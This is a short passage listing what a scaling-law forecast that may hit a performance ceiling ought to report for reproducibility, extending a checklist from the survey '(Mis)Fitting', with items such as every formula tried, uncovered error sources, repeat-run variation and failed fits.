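The survey *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) includes a checklist for making scaling laws reproducible, which covers the formula, the training setup, the collection of data and the fitting algorithm. A forecast that may involve a ceiling should also include the following:

- the forecast at a named scale, with the method, data and test it assumes;
- the distance from the largest fitted run to that scale;
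- every formula tried, with its forecast and its ceiling, if it has one;
- the sources of error that the interval covers, and those it leaves out;
- the number of repeat runs and how much they differed;
- the profile of the ceiling, or a statement that the data set no upper limit;
- any limits on the search and any prior on the ceiling, with the reasons for them;
- the number of failed or discarded fits;
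- the results of high-end hold-outs over a similar distance, and the coverage of past intervals;
- the scores themselves, so that others can fit a different formula.
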